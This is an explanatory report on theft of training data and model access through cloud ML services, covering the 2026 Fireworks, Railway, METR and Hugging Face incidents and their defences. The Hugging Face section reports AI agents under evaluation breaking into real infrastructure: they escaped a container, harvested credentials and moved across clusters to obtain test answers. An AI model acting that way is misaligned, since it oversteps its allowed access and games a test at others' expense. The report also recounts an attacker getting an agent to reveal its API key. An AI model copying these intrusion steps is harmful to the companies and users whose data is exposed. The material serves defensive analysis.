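# Cloud machine-learning APIs as targets for training-data theft

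## What a cloud machine-learning API is and where training data sits in it

A machine-learning API is an interface that lets a customer's software send data to a model on a provider's computers and get results back. The customer pays to use the model but does not receive a copy of it. Each request includes a secret credential, such as an API key or a password, and the provider usually charges by the token, a unit of text about four characters long in English. As traffic through these APIs has grown, companies have sent more of their writing and questions through computers they do not run, and providers keep some of that data.

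Training-data theft means taking, without permission, data that someone used to train a model or that would be valuable for training one. Under this definition, a company that has never trained a model can still lose training data, because someone else could train on its stored questions and answers.

### Three kinds of service

The simplest product is inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. With OpenAI's API, for example, a program sends a prompt and one of OpenAI's models returns an answer. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data that customers send this way unless they opt in, but it still stores some of that data.

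Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a customer's own, usually small, dataset. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers it for Amazon's own Nova models, Meta's Llama models and one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. OpenAI also sells fine-tuning but is phasing it out. It stopped taking new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

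On a managed training platform such as Amazon SageMaker AI, customers train models themselves on processors, storage and software that the provider supplies. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced that customers could fine-tune more open-weight models this way without setting up servers. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers set during training.

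The boundary between the last two products is blurry. Customers of Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for others, can no longer upload a dataset. Instead, their own machines read the data and send it in batches to Fireworks' processors.

### One dataset, eight copies

Larkfield, an invented travel insurer, wants a model to draft replies in its house style, so it decides to fine-tune one on Bedrock using 50,000 old support conversations. If each conversation runs to 1,000 tokens, the set comes to 50 million tokens, or about 200 megabytes of text. Anyone with access could download it in under a minute on an ordinary office connection.

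Larkfield's staff export the help-desk conversations to a file in a storage bucket, a container for files in a cloud provider's storage service. Each line of the file pairs a customer's messages with the reply the model should learn to give. AWS's *Model requirements for training and validation* lists a default limit of 10,000 records for several models, so Larkfield has to either pick a model whose limit AWS will raise or train on a fifth of the records and leave the rest in the bucket.

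The provider then gets its own copy of the training files. On Bedrock, the training job downloads them from the customer's bucket, according to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*. Providers differ in how long they keep this second copy. Oracle does not retain it after the job ends, according to its *Data Handling in Generative AI*. OpenAI keeps an uploaded file until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry time the customer has set. Its zero data retention option, under which it does not store prompts and answers after responding, does not cover uploaded files or fine-tuning jobs.

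Before training, a program called a tokeniser converts the text into tokens and gives each token a number. Fireworks tells its customers that this step is neither encryption nor anonymisation, because anyone with the matching tokeniser can turn the numbers back into words. Batches also pass through memory, queues and retry buffers, and Fireworks does not promise that every copy disappears when an operation finishes. A debugging option in Fireworks writes examples to another file, 20 by default or the whole set if the customer chooses.

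During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model. OpenAI keeps one from each of the last three passes through the data. Fireworks saves one about every half hour in its lighter form of fine-tuning, and normally stores checkpoints for 30 days. When the job ends, Bedrock puts the finished weights in a bucket that AWS controls and a file of metrics in a bucket that Larkfield chose. Larkfield then tests the model on conversations it held back from training. The evaluation records from these tests contain real customers' questions and the model's answers.

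Once the model is in service, new text accumulates. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. According to Fireworks' *Zero Data Retention*, the company stores no prompts or answers for open models unless the customer opts in. Larkfield may also use a gateway, software that passes an application's requests to one or more model providers and holds the credentials for them. If the gateway keeps a log, that log can cover every provider.

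| Copy | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Source bucket | Larkfield staff and software with permission on the bucket; the Bedrock training job |
| Upload | The provider's training system; where the provider keeps the file, also anyone whose Larkfield credential reaches stored files |
| Processed copy | The provider's training systems, and staff who can reach their memory or error reports |
| Checkpoints | Larkfield accounts with rights over the job, which can run a checkpoint like the finished model; the provider holds the files |
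| Finished weights | AWS controls the bucket; Larkfield accounts with permission can query the model |
| Evaluation records | Everyone with access to the test files, and whoever grades the answers |
| Prompt logs | A limited group of the provider's staff; Larkfield's developers, if they keep logs of their own |
| Gateway logs | The gateway's administrators, and the hosting company if Larkfield does not run it |

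Providers describe in some detail who can read prompt logs. On Foundry, its platform for hosted models, Microsoft may set aside a sample of prompts and answers when its software detects possible abuse. Authorised employees can then use secured workstations to look up individual requests, once a manager approves. Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* reported that OpenAI gave access to authorised employees and to specialised contractors under confidentiality terms. These are the companies' own accounts, and customers have few ways to check them. Most of the people and programs that can read Larkfield's data are probably at Larkfield, because Larkfield issues the credentials for the bucket, the job, the model and the gateway.

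### What a thief could take

The dataset is the obvious target. Larkfield's conversations contain names, policy numbers, travel dates and medical details. A criminal could sell these details, use them to write convincing fraudulent emails, or demand money for not publishing them. A rival developer would care less about the travellers than about the replies, which Larkfield paid skilled staff to write. It would not need many replies, since OpenAI reports improvements from fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples. An intelligence service might want to know who is travelling where.

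The model may also contain some of the same information. Memorisation occurs when a model retains passages of its training data closely enough to reproduce them. OpenAI treats it as an ordinary risk of fine-tuning and one reason to keep earlier checkpoints to fall back on. Someone who can query the model, or who has copied a checkpoint, might therefore recover pieces of the dataset without access to the bucket, even after the bucket has been emptied. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told Microsoft's product teams to ask what would happen if an attacker rebuilt their training data by querying the model.

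Data extracted this way is likely to be patchy, which makes it poorly suited to a criminal who sells records in bulk. But a state interested in one traveller needs only that traveller's record, and a single diagnosis can be enough for blackmail. A rival who copies the weights gets the working model and any training data it has memorised.

Daily use keeps producing new data, including prompts, answers and traces, which are stored records of an AI agent's sessions with the code it worked on and the tools it called. These records can easily become training data. Microsoft's Stored completions feature saves pairs of prompts and answers from a live application so that customers can build fine-tuning datasets from them, and OpenAI's fine-tuning guide recommends logged data as a source of examples. Rivals can also use a strong model's answers for distillation, the training of one model on the answers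 of another.

Criminals can search the same records for credentials that employees have pasted into prompts. If a credential gives access to a paid model, they can use the model on the owner's account or resell the access, a practice known as LLMjacking. States may value the records because they are current. The prompt log of an engineering firm or a ministry shows what its people are working on this week, whereas Larkfield's dataset contains nothing later than the day it was exported.

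### Who has to guard what

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers, an arrangement called shared responsibility. AWS's *Data protection* makes AWS responsible for the infrastructure that runs its cloud, and the customer responsible for controlling its own content and for the security settings of the services it uses. So AWS is at fault if an intruder breaks into the servers underneath Bedrock, while Larkfield is at fault if it leaves its bucket open to the public or if a former employee's password still works.

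The customer's share of the work depends on what it buys. Microsoft distinguishes three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application on top of it, and the way people use the application. A customer who buys a finished product such as Copilot leaves most of the technical work to Microsoft. A customer who builds a custom model does far more of it, and Microsoft advises against this for organisations without deep expertise in data science and security. In every arrangement, Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for identity, devices and access.

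The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides an AI system into five layers and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component, because otherwise the model's maker, the cloud provider and the application team can each blame the others after an incident. Under the framework, the platform provider supplies the controls for identity and access, but the customer's organisation remains accountable.

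Responsibility for fine-tuning is harder to assign. CoSAI makes the model's maker accountable for it and the application developer responsible for carrying it out. But on Bedrock the maker cannot see customers' prompts and answers or Bedrock's logs, and AWS does not share tuning data with the maker. If Larkfield tunes a Llama model there, CoSAI's division makes Meta accountable for a job it cannot observe. The division in AWS's guidance seems more workable. The customer controls the training data and the customised model, and the maker controls the original model and the data used to train it.

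### Who is asking, and what they may do

A request must pass two checks before it reaches the data. Authentication establishes who is asking, usually with a credential, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. On Microsoft's Foundry, for example, two employees can both log in, but one with the User role can train a model but not deploy it, while one with the Owner role can do both.

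Programs go through the same checks. A service account is an identity for software, with its own permissions, and Bedrock runs training jobs under a similar identity called a service role. To set up the role, Larkfield first creates a trust relationship that allows Bedrock to act under it, then attaches a policy listing what the role may access. AWS recommends granting only the access the job needs, which here means reading the training and validation files and writing to the output bucket. A hurried engineer could instead grant access to every bucket in the account. The job would run just as well, so the extra access could go unnoticed until someone misused the role.

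A thief with a stolen credential passes authentication because the credential is valid. How much the thief can take then depends on what the credential is authorised to do. If the key in Larkfield's chat application can only be used to send prompts to the tuned model, whoever steals it can run up a bill and try to extract memorised text. A thief who can also use the key to list and read stored files can take all 50,000 conversations. Marshall and colleagues observed that many attacks on machine-learning systems begin with legitimate access to an API, and they asked product teams whether they could revoke a partner's access promptly.

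AWS encrypts the training files by default with a key that it manages, but the storage service decrypts them for any caller with permission to read the bucket, so this encryption does not stop a thief who has that permission. If Larkfield uses its own key, the caller also needs permission to use that key, and the company can block access by denying either permission.

Permissions can also outlast the work they were granted for. Fireworks has retired a feature that read training files directly from customers' buckets, but the access customers granted for it stays active until they remove it.

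## The Fireworks AI breach of October 2026

In October 2026 an intruder used Fireworks' access to its customers' storage to steal data. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July. By mid-November three customers had told their users about stolen data and traced the theft to Fireworks. They were Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents; Uber, the ride-hailing company; and Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents.

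Most of the dates below come from the timeline that David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compiled from the companies' notices.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and warns Uber, which cuts its data connections |
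| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through a cloud host |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached a small dataset |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns Notion that customers' data may be involved |
| 9 November | Fireworks widens its account to include datasets and incomplete model weights |
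| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes its full account |

### What Fireworks disclosed, and when

The intruder used Fireworks' internal credentials to access environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are named settings that a program reads when it starts. These belonged to evaluation jobs, the automated tests that customers run on their models. Customers had stored API keys and other credentials there because a test may have to call another company's service, for instance to have a different model grade the answers. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the internal credentials.

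Fireworks told customers in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to their models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) dates that bulletin to 9 October, three days after the discovery.

Two weeks later, on 23 October, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had its own security incident. The next day the intruder used that company's systems to reach the machines and ran an unauthorised workload on them, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day and, according to 杨, has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

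By 9 November Fireworks had brought in Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It now said the intruder had also taken account and billing information, including invoices, balances and records of credit use, and, for a limited set of accounts, stored credentials, datasets and incomplete model weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, ties these findings to the early October intrusion. The first bulletin was therefore incomplete when Fireworks published it, and the break-in of 24 October does not explain all the additional losses. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the later breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

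Three days into an investigation, "no evidence" may only mean that nobody has checked the right logs yet. A customer reassured by the first bulletin would have replaced its API keys but gone a month without treating its datasets as stolen.

If the incomplete weights were checkpoints from unfinished training jobs, they may contain memorised passages of the training data. If they were finished models that the intruder only partly copied, they are probably much less useful.

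Prompts and answers from live requests do not seem to have been stolen. Fireworks found no evidence of theft and pointed out that its inference service stores none of them by default. This is another "no evidence" finding, but a more convincing one, because an intruder cannot copy old prompts that were never stored.

Fireworks has since replaced credentials and service accounts, removed excess permissions and restricted the routes between its networks. It also temporarily suspended self-service dataset uploads and downloads, Yang reported, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection.

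### The damage to three customers

Cursor's loss is the clearest case of training-data theft. The company shared data with Fireworks through a storage bucket and had issued Fireworks a read-only key to it. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy data from the bucket. The attacker could not have used the key to tamper with the data. The bucket held traces of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. Cursor had permission to train models on these traces because the users had not turned on its Privacy Mode.

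The theft affected a small share of users. Fewer than 0.05% of those outside Privacy Mode had traces in the stolen data, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. But most of the damage came from those credentials, which Cursor had failed to redact. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online business tools that Cursor uses. Cursor does not explain why credentials from agent traces would open its own tools. A likely reason is that its engineers write code with Cursor, so their sessions would be among the traces.

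The attacker took archived source code, customer support conversations, usage figures, contact details and summaries of some agent sessions from the business tools. The attacker also got some of the credentials that users had sent to the support team.

On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to plant altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code editor extension in the cache that serves downloads from Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received one. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, the altered extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up a hidden remote connection. On most machines the attacker could not have logged in through this connection, because the code contained errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. Like Fireworks, Cursor had to widen its first account, raising the number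 of malicious versions from one to two in an update two weeks later.

According to David, who worked from the notice Uber sent to Iowa's attorney general, the intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to enter a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks and read drivers' licence data. Fireworks had discovered the misuse the day before the theft but did not warn Uber until two days after it. Uber's alerts never went off, probably because the account was entitled to read the data.

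Uber has not said how many drivers were affected in total. Stan (2026), in *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack*, counted 7,870 people across filings in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island. Uber also notified people in California and Illinois without giving a count, so the real figure is almost certainly higher. It is still unclear why an AI inference company had access to driving licences. Uber referred questions to Fireworks, which did not answer reporters' specific questions.

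Notion used Fireworks to classify chats with its AI assistant, so that a feature called Insights could show customers how they were using AI. It was not training a model, but someone else could train one on the transcripts. Notion's day-by-day account, *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), shows how slowly the extent of such a theft can emerge. On 2 November Fireworks reported the loss of a small dataset, which Notion found contained only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had at Fireworks. Fireworks did not warn that customers' data might be involved until 6 November, and it took two more days to confirm which dataset. The deletion came at least ten days after the last known intrusion, too late to protect anything the intruder had already copied.

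The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For the vast majority of these, the chats had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. This makes it harder to search the transcripts for one company's secrets, but the text can still identify the writer. For example, a pasted contract usually names the parties. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or API key they had typed into a chat.

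All three companies point to Fireworks, but none has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three losses. Uber's dates fit the misuse that Fireworks found on 6 October. Cursor has not said when the attacker copied its bucket. When Bloomberg reported on the 24 October breach, a Fireworks spokesperson said the company was working with "Notion, Cursor and others" to manage the incident, which suggests but does not establish a connection with the later intrusion. The person who stole Cursor's key may have sold it to whoever planted the extension.

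### The trade in stolen model access

Fireworks links the attack to a financially motivated group that steals and resells access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024 and likens the practice to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on a victim's computers. An LLMjacker needs only a working key and does not have to take over any computers.

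Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, examines this trade using cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled during the year. Muncaster (2026) reported in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that some victims ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. One thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second.

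Criminals now specialise, with some breaking in to steal credentials and others running what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes one called Jet Night, which sells unlimited use for about $60 a month and which Google believes runs on stolen keys. A service selling at that price shifted almost $1 million in model costs onto one company, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). An honest reseller would need roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 to pay for that much use, while a thief can profit from the first subscriber.

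Companies that do not use AI can be victims too. In several of Mandiant's cases, attackers found cloud credentials and switched on a model service that the victim had never activated. Other attackers tested stolen keys with requests for a single token of output, which were small enough that the victim's detection tools missed them.

Criminals also look for AI systems that their owners have left open to the internet. Techzine reported that decoy servers run by researchers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in one such campaign between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

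In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. The researcher had built the app with AI, and a fault in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the agents' dashboard open to anyone for several days. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026), an attacker got an agent to reveal its API key and used the key for three weeks. The credits were worth nearly $29,000 a day, although the model's provider had given them to METR for free. METR did not notice the theft immediately because its own experiments use so many tokens, and it had set no spending limit.

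The thieves had to work harder at Railway, which hosts other companies' software. On 20 October 2026 they used a previously unknown flaw in the company's build system to read files on its servers, where they found an internal credential. The credential failed on several systems before it worked on the one that managed internal tasks. There they found a copy of Railway's code, which revealed a misconfigured login mechanism that let them obtain temporary cloud credentials. They used these to reach the database of customers' environment variables and to get the information needed to decrypt them. The attack lasted 26 hours. TechRadar (2026) reported that roughly $740,000 of AI use was charged to the stolen keys. The thieves may have been able to read the variables of up to 100,000 customer workspaces, though Railway does not treat that figure as a count of victims.

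Railway believes that the thieves sold the keys, possibly to people who used them for distillation. If so, the buyers wanted training data from the models rather than from Railway's customers. The attack ended two days before the incident at Fireworks' cloud host, but only the timing suggests a connection.

### Whether the thieves wanted the data

Much of what happened at Fireworks fits the trade in stolen access. The attacker took API keys from evaluation jobs and later ran a workload on Fireworks' machines. A reseller could use account balances and records of credit use to choose which accounts to rob. Copying datasets would also fit if the attacker was looking for more keys. Once inside a company, the LLMjackers in Google's report searched its code, logs and databases for credentials, and traces of coding sessions are a good place to find them. The attacker may have wanted Cursor's traces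 mainly for the few credentials they contained.

Uber's driver records are harder to explain this way. Driving licence details are useful for identity fraud but not for running a model. An intruder who copied everything within reach to sort later would also have taken the driver records.

In May 2026, attackers who seem to have been in the same business spent some time probing METR's public systems, apparently looking for access to advanced models. METR had accidentally left open a route to unpublished evaluation data, and the attackers tried it in passing. METR found no sign that they noticed the flaw or took any data. Microsoft (2026) described other attacks on AI infrastructure in which the same break-in could give attackers credentials, computing power to sell and access to data.

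Fireworks' account of the motive warrants caution. The company's customers have lost data, and they may find a gang seeking computing time less alarming than one seeking their files. Fireworks says evidence links the group to the early October intrusion, but Claims Journal reported that the company gave no information about who was responsible for the breach of 24 October. No group has claimed responsibility for the theft.

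Resale of model access still seems the most likely reason for the break-in, with the datasets as a by-product. This is only limited reassurance for the datasets' owners. A reseller is less likely than a rival to train a model on Cursor's traces, but it already has a business selling stolen goods and could sell the traces to someone who would train on them.

### Where the chain could have broken

Some of the weak points were at Fireworks. Its internal credentials gave access to secrets that customers had stored, and its development machines provided a route to customer data. Customers could not have fixed either problem, but they controlled the keys they gave Fireworks, which data those keys could access, and the alarms on their own storage.

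An ordinary key works until someone revokes it. A short-lived credential expires by itself, for example after an hour, and the supplier's software must then request another. Fireworks discovered the misuse on 6 October, a day before the theft from Uber. If the credentials for Uber's environment had lasted an hour and Fireworks had stopped renewing them on 6 October, the theft would probably have failed. But an intruder who controls the system that requests renewals can request them too. The thieves at Railway succeeded with temporary credentials.

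A company can also make a key work only from specified networks. If Cursor's bucket had accepted requests only from Fireworks' training servers, a thief could not have used the key from a computer elsewhere. This might not have stopped the theft, because by 24 October the intruder was running software on Fireworks' own development machines, and a rule that admitted every Fireworks address would have let those machines in. The list of allowed addresses has to be narrow, and someone has to update it whenever the supplier moves its servers.

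Redaction was the next safeguard against the theft spreading once the attacker had the traces. Redaction software finds strings that look like credentials and replaces them with a placeholder before the text is stored. Many API keys are fairly easy to find because they have a recognisable prefix and length. Passwords are harder because they can look like any other word. If a company's traces contain 10,000 credentials and its software catches 99.9% of them, ten remain, and Cursor's attacker may not have needed that many. Redaction is still worth doing, because a model learns nothing useful from an API key and might memorise it.

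Regularly replacing credentials deals with some of what redaction misses. Most of Cursor's traces dated from 2025, yet in the autumn of 2026 the attacker could still use credentials from the collection. If those credentials came from the 2025 traces, they still worked at least nine months after the session that recorded them.

Deleting the old traces would have been the surest protection, since it removes both the training data and any credentials in it. Cursor was keeping them for what it calls "historical offline analysis". A company that trains models has reason to keep old data, because it may want it to train the next model. But Fireworks did not need standing access to last year's sessions. Cursor could have moved them to storage that no supplier's key could open, and copied back only what each job required.

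Alerts are the last resort, and they are hard to set when the thief uses a valid account. A training job reads a whole dataset at once, so an alert for every large read would go off each time the supplier did its work, and staff would soon ignore it. A better alert compares each read with what the company expects. It would go off if the supplier's account copied a year of traces when no job was scheduled, or read from an address it had never used. METR had much the same problem with spending, because three weeks of theft looked like ordinary research.

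Google's researchers recommend spending caps, limits on which models a key can call, multifactor authentication and searches of code repositories for exposed keys. They also advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical incident. Spending caps would have reduced the losses at METR and Railway, whereas spend alerts alone would have helped only if someone had acted in time. Caps would have done little for Cursor or Uber, because downloading a dataset of a few hundred megabytes from a bucket adds almost nothing to the bill.

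Cursor has since made several of these changes. It deactivated the key it had issued to Fireworks, cut off Fireworks' access to every shared dataset and moved its inference traffic elsewhere. It replaced every exposed credential it found, starting with the riskiest, and then all the other credentials in use across its internal systems. It has also extended network restrictions across its service providers "where possible", since not every service offers them. It now scans all its code repositories for credentials and has expanded the scanning to other internal data. Its list of completed changes does not include keeping stored traces for less time.

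## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intruder at Fireworks used the company's own credentials. Three months earlier, an intruder got into Hugging Face by uploading a dataset. Hugging Face runs a website where people share machine-learning models and datasets. Its computers open uploaded files automatically, and the intruder's dataset let them run code on the machine that opened it.

### Why the service opens strangers' files

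Visitors to Hugging Face can look through a dataset on its web page before downloading it. The page shows basic statistics and a table, 100 rows at a time, that visitors can search and filter, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation*. To produce this page, Hugging Face has to read the file in advance. People upload data in many formats, so the company converts the first 5GB of every dataset to Parquet, a format for large tables, according to its *Hub documentation*. Hugging Face has also offered this conversion for paying customers' private datasets, so the same service handles private data and files uploaded by strangers.

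The programs that do the conversion are called workers. A worker that only read rows of text and numbers would be fairly safe, but some datasets need more processing. For example, a researcher's data might sit in a zip archive on a university website and need rearranging before use. The easiest solution is to publish a short program, called a loading script, that downloads the archive and turns it into rows. Whoever loads the dataset runs the script, and a malicious script can do anything that person's account can do.

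Templates are a less obvious way for code to get in. Many datasets come with a configuration file that tells the software where the data is and how to read it. This file can contain templates, which are text with blanks for the software to fill in, such as a file name with a blank for the year. Some template languages fill a blank by evaluating an expression, and an attacker can write one that runs other code.

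Shared models carry the same risk. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes how a widely used Hugging Face library can download Python code along with a model and run it if the user has turned on an option to trust such code. Platforms like Hugging Face host more than 2.1 million models, too many for staff to check by hand. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and uses two outside scanning services, while PyTorch Hub, another model-sharing site, documents no explicit security measures.

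Hugging Face had known for years that loading scripts were dangerous. In October 2023 its staff turned off the viewer for datasets that contained them because "some people were abusing it", according to the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. The intruder of July 2026 got in by two other routes. Chizhik (2026) noted in *Hugging Face Hacked* that Hugging Face had built both as convenience features.

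### From one file to several clusters

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents whose owner the company did not know. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack came from a combination of its own models under internal testing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

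The disclosure named two flaws in dataset processing that each let an outsider run code. Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July, and the security software company Elastic used it to describe in more detail how the intruder got in. The intruder first tried to make a worker request information from the cloud provider's internal service, which can hand out credentials. This failed because Hugging Face allowed workers to fetch data only from approved addresses.

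The intruder then read files on the worker itself using HDF5, a scientific data format in which one file can point to another for its contents. The intruder's file pointed to files on the worker, and the worker returned their contents, including its own source code and credentials from its environment variables, the same kind of settings that the Fireworks intruder later read in customers' evaluation jobs. After that, the intruder put code into a template in a dataset's configuration, and the worker ran it.

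At this point the intruder controlled one program, the worker, which ran in a container. A container separates a program from others on the same machine, but they all share the machine's operating system. The intruder escaped the container and took control of the machine. There it collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud account and clusters (groups of machines that run software together) and used them to move into several internal clusters. It also used a stolen key to Hugging Face's private network, which runs on Tailscale software.

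The first recorded action was on 9 July, on a machine outside Hugging Face, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The intruder entered Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off the intruder's access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions from the whole campaign. Most of them failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

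The intruder was looking for answers to a test of hacking skills, and it was careful in some ways. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that whenever the intruder sent the cloud provider a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

### What the intruder reached

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

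The July timeline identified five customer datasets. Hugging Face first said they contained answers to the test, then corrected this on 30 July to say only that their names and files suggested a connection to the test. Elastic's summary, which uses the earlier description, lists these five as the only customer content the intruder accessed. Neither Elastic nor *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists any partner's data.

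The intruder took only five datasets despite having so much access, probably because of their purpose. Someone looking for medical records or a rival's training data would have searched for different datasets and might have taken many more.

The intruder also reached an internal database, records of searches on the dataset service, and a few source-code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to access stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the intruder opened one stored object containing 136 keys. It had also obtained write access.

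It does not seem to have used that permission on anything the public downloads. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications hosted on the site. It also checked its published software packages and found them clean. A single altered package could have spread the attack to every company that installed it.

The evidence on copying is weaker. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had copied the database in bulk, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that this finding covers only the records the company reviewed. The finding is still stronger evidence than Fireworks' first bulletin, because Hugging Face had a log of the intruder's actions.

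Hugging Face closed both entry routes, replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace theirs as a precaution. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The intruder had scattered code from hacking exercises across the company's machines, and staff struggled to tell it from code that would preserve hidden access, so they rebuilt any machine they were unsure about.

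### Formats that cannot carry code

The simplest defence is to refuse any dataset that comes with a program. Since 2023, Hugging Face's staff have told dataset owners to remove their scripts and upload a plain format such as CSV, which stores a table as lines of text, or Parquet if they want to use the viewer.

This shifts work to the people who publish data, and some of them cannot do it. In the forum thread *Dataset Viewer for dataset with downloadable data*, one user explained that a script was necessary because some of the data could not be hosted on Hugging Face. The viewer was therefore unavailable for that dataset.

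Banning scripts would not have stopped the first step in July, because the HDF5 file only had to point to another file. A safe format must also prevent files from referring to anything outside themselves, and the configuration that comes with the data needs the same restriction. Hugging Face could accept only Parquet and require owners to convert their data before uploading it, but it would then lose many of the casual uploads that make the site useful. The software that reads Parquet might also have a flaw.

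### Disposable machines

A service that accepts many formats should therefore assume that some file will eventually take over the worker that opens it. Chizhik compares dataset processing to the systems that automatically build and test code, and recommends the same controls for both. In the strictest arrangement, the service opens each file in a new virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine has no credentials or network connection, and the service deletes it when the job ends.

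The intruder would have gained very little in July if the worker had run in a virtual machine with no credentials and no way to contact the intruder or other machines. The HDF5 file could still have exposed the worker's source code, and the template could still have run code inside the virtual machine. To get any further, the intruder would have needed another flaw that let it break out of the virtual machine, and such flaws are rarer than ways out of a container.

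The extra machines cost money. If a service opens 100,000 files a day, each on a new machine that takes two seconds to start, the starts use about 56 hours of machine time a day, or a little more than two machines running around the clock. That is cheap for a company of Hugging Face's size, though the cost rises if machines take longer to start or sit idle between jobs.

The lack of a network is probably the harder restriction. A separate program has to fetch each file, pass it to the isolated machine and collect the finished table. That program has network access and credentials, so it must never interpret the file itself. It must also treat the table as untrusted, because a hijacked worker can write anything there. Datasets that download part of their contents from elsewhere will stop working unless the fetching program can collect those parts first.

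### A separate identity for each job

Some jobs need credentials, for example to read a customer's private dataset. If every job runs under the same service account, an intruder who takes over one worker can read everything that any job can read. The service could instead give each job its own identity, with permission to read one dataset and write one result. An intruder who uploaded a dataset and hijacked the job processing it could then read only that dataset.

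After the intrusion, Tailscale similarly recommended that programs prove their identity to the network each time they connect, so that no long-lasting key is stored on a machine where an intruder could find it. It also recommended logging which machines connect to each other, and acknowledged that safer default settings could have reduced the risk. Tailscale sells these features, but the theft of a key in this intrusion supports its argument against long-lasting keys.

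Separate identities take work to maintain. Engineers have to decide what each kind of job may do and update its permissions whenever the job changes. If they forget a permission, the job fails. No job can start when the system that issues the identities is down. Broad accounts are popular largely because they avoid this trouble.

### Alerts within minutes

Hugging Face found the intrusion with AI software that sorts through security alerts and looks for connections between them. Even so, the intruder was inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, including a weekend. The changes Hugging Face made afterwards included an alert that reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

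Such alerts work well on a dataset worker because it normally only reads a file and writes a table. Elastic recommends an alert when a worker starts a command shell or download tool, when it connects to an unfamiliar address, and when something on the machine collects credentials. Companies should also watch for signs that stolen credentials are being used elsewhere, such as an account suddenly listing all the credentials stored in a cluster.

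The main burden is staff time. Someone has to be on call on nights and weekends, and many of the alerts will be false. For instance, machines that build software install packages all day, which can look like an attack. Elastic advises adjusting noisy rules to each machine's job, but keeping alerts about credentials and outgoing connections on everywhere. A company can also let software cut off a suspicious conversion worker automatically. A false alarm then causes one failed conversion, which the service can run again.

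### What automation changes for defenders

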